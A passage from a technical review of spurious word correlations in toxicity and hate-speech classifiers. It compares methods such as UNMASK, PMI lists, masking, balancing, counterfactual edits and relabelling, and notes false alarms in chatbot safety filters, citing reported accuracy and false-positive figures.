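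A failed test can also mean that there was too little data. The pattern with the highest odds ratio in MNLI, about 10, was a word like "always" or "every" in one sentence and a word like "never" or "no" in the other. This pattern failed the test for both BERT and RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation does not guarantee that a model uses a pattern. But removing the pattern lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points on average, about as much as for some patterns that passed. The test had only 27 edited pairs, and Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

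### Why the measured effects are upper bounds

When a comment has several of the ten patterns, GPT-4o tries to remove them all at once. Every pattern it removes then gets credit for the whole change in the score.

Suppose a classifier gives "You people are idiots" a 90% probability of being toxic, and edited versions receive these scores:

| What the edit removes | Probability of "toxic" | Fall |
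|---|---|---|
| Only the "you" pattern | 80% | 10 points |
| Only the derogatory term | 40% | 50 points |
| Both | 30% | 60 points |

UNMASK would record a fall of 60 points for each pattern, although removing "you" alone lowers the probability by only 10. The recorded figure is therefore an upper bound on what each pattern contributes, provided that all the removed patterns raise the probability. If one lowered it, the recorded fall could understate the other's effect.

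An edit can also change things that are not on the list of patterns. Removing "you" from a comment may require rewriting the whole sentence, which can make it longer or more formal, and the classifier may respond to those changes too.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran a stricter test on CivilComments in which GPT-4o removed one pattern and kept the others. Nine of the ten patterns still passed on BERT. Interjections failed, with a p-value of 0.068, above the required 0.01. The stricter test separates the effect of one pattern from the effects of the others, but the edit can still change a comment's tone.

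### UNMASK compared with a PMI list

Without using the identity labels in CivilComments, UNMASK found patterns that covered six of the eight labeled groups, including Black people, Muslims and LGBTQ people, but not men or women. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults and covered none of these groups. A PMI list of 100 words might have included some identity terms too, so the comparison applies only to short lists.

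Ravuru and Srivastava then tested whether the patterns were useful for correcting BERT. They retrained its last layer on samples balanced so that each pattern appeared equally often in toxic and harmless comments. They divided the test comments into 16 groups, one for toxic and one for harmless comments about each of the eight identities, and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where BERT did worst.

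| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (BERT without retraining) | 59.0% | 1.3 |
| Ten words with the highest PMI | 64.8% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o's suggestions without filtering | 65.1% | 4.2 |
| PMI words that passed UNMASK's statistical filters | 68.2% | 0.9 |
| UNMASK | 71.8% | 1.9 |

Even the plain PMI list helped, but its results varied a lot between runs. Statistical filtering raised the average by 3.4 points and made the results much more stable. Overall accuracy fell slightly with every method, from 92.6% without retraining to 91.0% with UNMASK.

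UNMASK's figure uses only the nine patterns that passed the stricter test. With all ten, its worst-group accuracy was 70.7% (standard deviation 2.8), 2.5 points above the filtered PMI list. That difference could be due to chance, since there were only three runs.

The ranking reversed under another training method, product of experts. A simple model first predicts the label from the patterns alone. The main model is then trained together with it, so the main model gains less from learning what the simple model can already predict. With this method, the PMI list reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.3%, compared with 66.0% for UNMASK.

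Ravuru and Srivastava explain why by comparing accuracy across 16 groups, made up of harmless and toxic comments about each of eight identities. Compared with the average of the three simpler methods, UNMASK was more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, and less accurate on toxic comments about all eight, by up to 5.9 points. BERT had become less likely to treat an identity term as a sign of toxicity, which reduced false alarms but made it miss more toxic comments. Average accuracy over the 16 groups was about 78% for every method. Which list looks better therefore depends on whether false alarms or missed toxic comments matter more.

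Like word lists, UNMASK also can't find a shortcut based on a topic or writing style that no simple rule captures, because each of its patterns has to be a rule that code can check.

### Identifying the training data from a model

The correlations a model learns can reveal which dataset it was trained on. In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) built a table of keyword–label associations for a model by measuring how closely its internal representation of each of several thousand keywords matched its representation of each label. To check whether a particular dataset was in the model's training data, they trained another model on that dataset alone, made the same table for it, and measured how similar the two tables were.

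The researchers tried this on datasets for recognising emotions, identifying writers' native languages and classifying sentences from medical abstracts. On the emotion datasets, the method scored 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It beat older methods by the most on the medical data, which they had divided by topic, so each part had its own vocabulary. On the native-language data, it did slightly worse than the best older method.

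An abuse detector trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets might contain a similar trace, with "football" close to "sexist". But Gobeajă and colleagues did not test abuse datasets, and their models had only 14 million parameters. The method needs access to a model's internal weights, so it can't be used on most commercial services. It can also misidentify the training dataset when another dataset has similar correlations.

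Even a clear match would not show that "football" changes the detector's decisions, because the tables describe only associations inside the model.

### False alarms in chatbot safety filters

Many chatbots use a separate model to screen prompts for harmful requests. These filters have a similar problem to abuse detectors, because words like "kill" appear in both dangerous and ordinary requests.

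Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested eight families of filters on harmless prompts containing words typical of attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. The filters flagged between 0% and 1.8% of prompts with one such word, and between 0% and 10.6% of prompts with three. IBM's Granite Guardian had the highest rate, while Google's ShieldGemma and the researchers' own LLaDA-Guard flagged none.

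The range was much wider on another set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. The largest version of ShieldGemma flagged 2% of them, LLaDA-Guard flagged 12%, and the smallest version of Granite Guardian flagged 72%. But ShieldGemma's average F1 on six datasets that also contained harmful text was only 36, compared with 85 for LLaDA-Guard.

Lek and colleagues also revealed prompts to the filters a little at a time and recorded the score at each step. In one example, several filters scored a prompt as almost certainly unsafe as soon as the phrase "credit card details" appeared, even when the card belonged to a fictional character. Moving the phrase to another part of the prompt could reverse the decision. This test links the error to a particular phrase more directly than a false positive rate does.

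In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) list harmless prompts that their own filter flagged. The filter classified a question about whether to "charge people for a newsletter" as non-violent crime. They attribute this error to the word "charge" but do not report replacing the word to check. The filter also classified "What is your least favorite part about family gatherings?" as hate and discrimination, although no word in that question is obviously alarming.

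## Removing, masking, rebalancing and relabelling

When a classifier relies on a word it should ignore, the most direct remedy is to change the training data and retrain it. Researchers have added, removed and edited posts, deleted or replaced words, and corrected labels.

### Adding harmless posts

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments, so its PMI with the toxic label was 2.6 bits. A classifier trained on the comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

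They added harmless text containing the word until the toxic share of comments with that word matched the base rate. If a word appears in n comments, t of them toxic, and the base rate is b, the number of harmless comments to add is t/b − n. About 9.6% of the test comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same rate, about 370 of the roughly 640 containing "gay" were toxic, and balancing the word would take 370/0.096 − 640, or roughly 3,200 additions.

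Dixon and colleagues started from a list of 51 identity terms and added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles for the most unbalanced ones. They assumed that the passages were harmless, which was true of 99.5% of the 1,000 they checked. Because toxic comments tended to be short, the team balanced each range of lengths separately. Otherwise the classifier could have learned that "gay" is harmless only in long comments.

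They then trained ten classifiers on the original comments, ten on the balanced data, and ten on the original comments plus 4,620 random passages. They tested the classifiers on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates. For each term, they measured the gap between its false positive rate and the overall rate. The gaps added up to 74.1 for the original data, 52.9 for the balanced data and 77.7 with random passages. With 51 terms, the sum for one classifier can't exceed 51, so these totals presumably cover all ten. If so, the average gap per term was about 15 percentage points with the original data and 10 with the balanced data.

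The random passages did not help, so the improvement did not come from extra text alone. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. But the template sentences are much simpler than real comments, and the method helps only with words that someone has listed. A list of identity terms would have missed "football", although adding ordinary tweets about matches would probably have weakened that shortcut too.

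### Deleting or masking words

Ramponi and Tonelli instead edited the training data, removing the identity terms and other tokens that their annotators had judged spurious. They trained BERT on posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab or Stormfront and tested each classifier on all four platforms, which gave 16 combinations.

Deletion turns the invented post "Muslims should all be deported" into "should all be deported". Masking replaces "Muslims" with a placeholder, which is the same for every word on the list. The test posts keep their original words, so the placeholder appears only in the training data.

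The table shows average results over three runs of each combination. The false positive rates cover only harmless posts that mention one of the identity terms.

| Change to the training data | Macro F1, same platform | False positives, same platform | Macro F1, other platforms | False positives, other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 17.4% | 64.0 | 23.6% |
| Identity terms deleted | 72.0 | 13.3% | 62.6 | 17.2% |
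| Identity terms masked | 72.3 | 9.1% | 62.0 | 11.8% |
| Other spurious words deleted | 72.7 | 18.0% | 63.9 | 25.6% |
| Other spurious words masked | 72.8 | 16.5% | 63.9 | 23.2% |

Masking identity terms halved the false positive rate on average. For the classifier trained on Twitter and tested on Stormfront, the rate fell from 40.2% to 11.6%, but macro F1 also fell, from 67.7 to 63.1. F1 fell in 14 of the 16 combinations. Some loss is expected, because the name of a group helps to separate hate speech from other insults.

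Deleting the other spurious words hardly changed average F1 on other platforms, although Ramponi and Tonelli had expected it to help classifiers perform well on new platforms. When the training data came from Twitter, deleting these words raised the false positive rate on all four platforms, to 54.2% on Stormfront. The deleted tokens included many word endings and common words such as "people" and "country". Deleting them left identity terms as a larger share of each post, so the classifier may have relied more on those terms.

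The tests on other platforms were also easier than a real move to a new platform, because the word list came from the labelled training posts of all four platforms, including the one used for testing. A moderator on a new platform would have no such labels.

### Why masking might work better than deletion

After "Muslims" is deleted, the classifier is still trained to label "should all be deported" as hateful, so it may transfer the association from "Muslims" to the words that remain. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that masking avoids this because the classifier learns to associate the placeholder with the label instead. That association does no harm because real posts never contain the placeholder.

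If this explanation is right, masking should work better than deletion for other words too. Their detailed results only partly support this. Masking identity terms gave a lower false positive rate than deleting them in all 16 combinations. For the other spurious words, masking did better in eight, worse in five and the same in three. In all eight, the classifier was trained on Twitter or Gab rather than Reddit or Stormfront. These rates come from posts that mention identity terms, so they don't show whether a word like "country" still causes false alarms.

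Alternatively, masking may make a classifier flag fewer posts, hateful or not. If the classifier learns to treat the placeholder as a sign of hate, it will score real hateful posts lower because they lack the placeholder. False positives would fall, but the classifier would miss more hate. For identity terms, macro F1 was lower with masking than with deletion in 10 of the 16 combinations, which fits this explanation. But F1 combines both kinds of error, and Ramponi and Tonelli do not report how much hate each classifier missed.

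Two further tests would help. The first adjusts each classifier's threshold so that both find the same share of hateful posts, then compares their false positive rates. The second inserts the placeholder into harmless posts. If the scores rise sharply, the classifier has learned to associate the placeholder with hate.

### Dropping posts and training against a word list

Shortcuts such as "football" make some posts easy to classify. Filtering drops the easy posts in the hope that the classifier will have to learn something better from the rest.

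Ramponi and Tonelli kept only the one-third of training posts on which BERT's predictions changed most during training. This had helped on other language tasks, but here it lowered average macro F1 on other platforms from 64.0 to 62.9 and raised the false positive rate from 23.6% to 26.0%.

Zhou and colleagues had already found in 2021 that filtering had little effect on bias in the Founta tweets. They studied three groups of words, whose presence correlated with the toxic label as follows:

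| Words | Correlation with "toxic" |
|---|---|
| Neutral identity terms, such as "gay" | 0.04 |
| Possibly offensive identity terms, such as slurs | 0.26 |
| Other possibly offensive words, such as swear words | 0.67 |

Rare words have low correlations with the label even when they predict it fairly well, so the correlation of 0.04 is not necessarily negligible. If 32% of all posts are toxic, words that appear in 1% of posts have a correlation of 0.04 when half of the posts containing them are toxic.

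Zhou and colleagues also tried a method similar to product of experts, in which a simple model predicted the label from the listed words alone. It lowered overall accuracy, as expected when swear words predict the label so well. The results for possibly offensive identity terms are hard to interpret because the reported false positive rates are consistent with a test set that has only about 14 harmless posts containing such a term. A single post would then change the rate by about seven percentage points.

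### How much to balance

Adding harmless posts and dropping easy ones are both ways of balancing a dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that too little balancing leaves correlations that a model can exploit, while too much removes what the model is supposed to learn. They illustrate the first problem with four phrases in which no single word predicts the label but every pair of words does.

They illustrate the second problem with two inputs, each 0 or 1, where the label is 1 if exactly one input is 1:

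| Inputs | Label | Added to balance the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | the same inputs with label 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | the same inputs with label 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | the same inputs with label 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | the same inputs with label 1 |

The original data are balanced in the sense that neither input alone predicts the label, but a model can still learn the rule from the pairs. After the additions, each pair appears equally often with each label, so the model has no rule to learn.

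Even after filtering, a stronger model can find patterns that the filter missed. The first models scored 47% on HellaSWAG, a test of common sense that was filtered this way, and later ones reached 93%.

The dilemma rules out perfect balancing, but Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing can help models generalise. Dixon and colleagues balanced only certain identity terms, which left insults and other signs of toxicity intact. UNMASK's balanced retraining was also partial, and it raised BERT's worst-group accuracy.

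Schwartz and Stanovsky generally want models to keep default assumptions, but they make an exception for social biases because they see good reason to stop a model from learning harmful stereotypes about groups. The association between "gay" and toxicity fits that exception. For other correlations, they recommend collecting more examples of negation, sarcasm and similar contexts, or using large language models that need few or no labelled examples.

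### Editing posts so that the label changes

Counterfactual editing means making the smallest edit that changes a post's correct label, then training on both versions. For example, an editor could replace "never" with "always" in "Women should never be allowed to announce football". "Women" and "football" then appear under both labels, so neither word distinguishes the two versions.

The editor could also make the post harmless by replacing "women" with "robots". But then "women" is the only difference between the hateful version and the harmless one, so the pair teaches the classifier that the word "women" makes a post hateful.

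Suppose a dataset has 1,000 posts, half of them hateful, and "women" appears in 100 hateful posts and 100 harmless ones, so its PMI with "hateful" is zero. Adding 100 harmless edits that keep "women" lowers the PMI to −0.45, while adding 100 that replace the word raises the PMI to 0.14.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, looked for this side effect. They trained classifiers with and without edited posts, then tested them on HateCheck and on posts with identity terms or gender words from other datasets. The table shows BERT's results without edited posts in training, then with them.

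| Test | Macro F1 | False positive rate | Abuse missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, posts with identity terms | 0.60 → 0.65 | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Sexism, posts with gender words | 0.57 → 0.65 | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.67 → 0.88 | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck posts about women | 0.49 → 0.53 | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |

In three of the four tests, training on edited posts helped BERT find more abuse but also caused more false alarms. On HateCheck, edits to identity terms or gender words led to the most false alarms. Mixing these edits with others, such as adding a negation, reduced the false alarms. An earlier paper, *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021), had warned that making identity terms more important could cause more false alarms.

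Hate speech detection on HateCheck was the exception. BERT stopped flagging sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", and Sen and colleagues suggest that the variety of edits helped. Similar writing in HateCheck and the training posts may also have helped, since Bertie Vidgen worked on both.

Writing edits by hand is slow, so *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) tested edits from three language models, ChatGPT, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice. On datasets other than the training data, human edits gave the best results for hate speech, with ChatGPT's edits close behind. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best.

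The other two models often failed to change the post enough. Polyjuice turned "I do not like female engineering teachers" into "I do not like female managers teachers". The researchers gave every edited post the opposite label without checking it, so this sentence would have counted as not sexist. A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but someone would still need to check a sample of the labels.

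### Training towards informative words

Niaouri, Ghilene and colleagues (2025), in *[MASK]ED*, did the opposite and had models focus more on the words that predict labels. The same word can appear in very different kinds of post, so a model that has learned the word's many contexts should be better at telling its uses apart.

Before training models on any labels, they gave them extra practice at restoring hidden words in posts from 13 English datasets. This exercise is also called masking, but it leaves the words in the data that later train the classifier. The penalty for failing to restore a word is

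−w × log p(correct word)

where w is the word's importance, between 0 and 1. A mistake on a word with importance 0.8 therefore counts four times as much as the same mistake on a word with importance 0.2. One way they measured importance was normalised PMI, averaged over the labels a word appears with. Another used topics that a program had found in the posts.

The weighted penalty gave a higher average F1 than the unweighted one with both measures. For BERT, hiding a quarter of the words worked best. But Niaouri and colleagues did not measure false positives on harmless posts with identity terms, so their method may have the same side effect as some counterfactual edits.

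Their PMI formula is also wrong. It takes the logarithm of p(w | c) / (p(w) × p(c)), which divides by the label's base rate, p(c), one time too many. If their code does the same, it adds 3.3 bits before normalisation to the score of every word for a label with a base rate of 10%, and it favours words from rare labels.

### Correcting the labels

If annotators misread a word, balancing or masking leaves their mistakes in the data. Zhou and colleagues tried to correct such mistakes for tweets in African American English. They used a language model to rewrite the tweets in white-aligned English, then gave each original tweet the label that a classifier predicted for its rewritten version. This changed the labels of 954 tweets.

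The reasoning is that a tweet should not be labelled toxic because of its dialect alone. Zhou and colleagues found that relabelling reduced dialect bias more than debiased training did. However, the new labels are only as accurate as the rewriting and the classifier. If the language model softens an insult while changing the dialect, a toxic tweet is labelled harmless.

Niaouri and colleagues used words to find wrong labels. Their most effective version works as follows:

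1. A program finds posts whose labels look wrong, based on a classifier's predictions.
2. Words that appear often in those posts get high scores.
3. Each post with a high-scoring word receives the label that its highest-scoring word most often has. Alternatively, the program deletes the post if its label differs.

On the combined datasets, relabelling raised macro F1 from about 60.2 to 66.9. It gave no improvement when the words were chosen by PMI instead. Results on single datasets varied widely. F1 rose from 77.0 to 87.1 on HatEval, a dataset about immigrants and women, but fell from 72.5 to 52.7 on a set of tweets about the 2020 US election.

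The rule can create artefacts because it bases labels on words. Suppose a word appears in 100 posts, 60 of them labelled hateful, and is the highest-scoring word in each. After relabelling, all 100 are labelled hateful and the word has the maximum PMI. Such labels are easier to predict, so if the researchers also relabelled the test posts, F1 could rise without the classifier getting better at recognising abuse. They describe correcting each dataset before training and do not mention leaving the test labels unchanged.

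They also published 38 examples of changed labels and judged 32 of the changes correct. One mistake was changing "frustration can be a b\*tch" from harmless to offensive. They accepted a change from harmless to hateful for a tweet that uses "n\*ggas" while denying that the people it describes are savages. The program made that change because of the word. Sap and colleagues warned about this kind of label, and Zhou and colleagues tried to correct such labels in the other direction.

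Limiting the program to words related to abuse made the results more consistent. With this limit, F1 on the election tweets fell only to 68.4. Niaouri and colleagues still think human annotators need to check the changes. The program is therefore best used to choose posts for people to relabel.

### The same remedies on more recent models

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies on CivilComments and found that none improved every measure of fairness. The table shows three of the results for BERT on comments about Black and white people. The gaps are differences between the two groups, and the last column is the average change in the predicted probability when one group's terms replace the other's.

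| Training data | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in share of toxic comments missed | Change after swapping terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.4% | 0.5 points | 10.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Balanced by group and label | 78.0% | 2.4 points | 10.6 points | 4.4 points |
| With copies that swap identity terms | 76.8% | 5.9 points | 18.5 points | 0.5 points |

Training on swapped copies made BERT treat the two groups' terms almost alike, but the gaps in errors on real comments grew. Comments about the two groups also differ in topic and wording, which swapping a few terms does not change. Balancing worked better for religion, reducing both the differences in false positive rates and the effect of swapping terms.

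The researchers also tested Qwen3-4B, a small language model from 2025, by asking it whether each comment was hateful. They gave it no labelled examples, which is one of the alternatives that Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend. But its false positive rates varied more than BERT's across comments about Christians, Muslims and Jews. The three groups' differences from their average added up to 21.1 percentage points for Qwen and 5.8 for BERT. Qwen was also less accurate on these comments, at 77.5% compared with 85.9%.

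Adding an instruction to be fair reduced the 21.1 points to 4.7 and raised accuracy to 80.5%, but the differences in accuracy between the three groups grew slightly, from 17.4 to 19.3 points. A larger model might do better. Avoiding labelled training data does not guarantee equal treatment, though, because a language model can learn associations with identity terms from its pretraining text.
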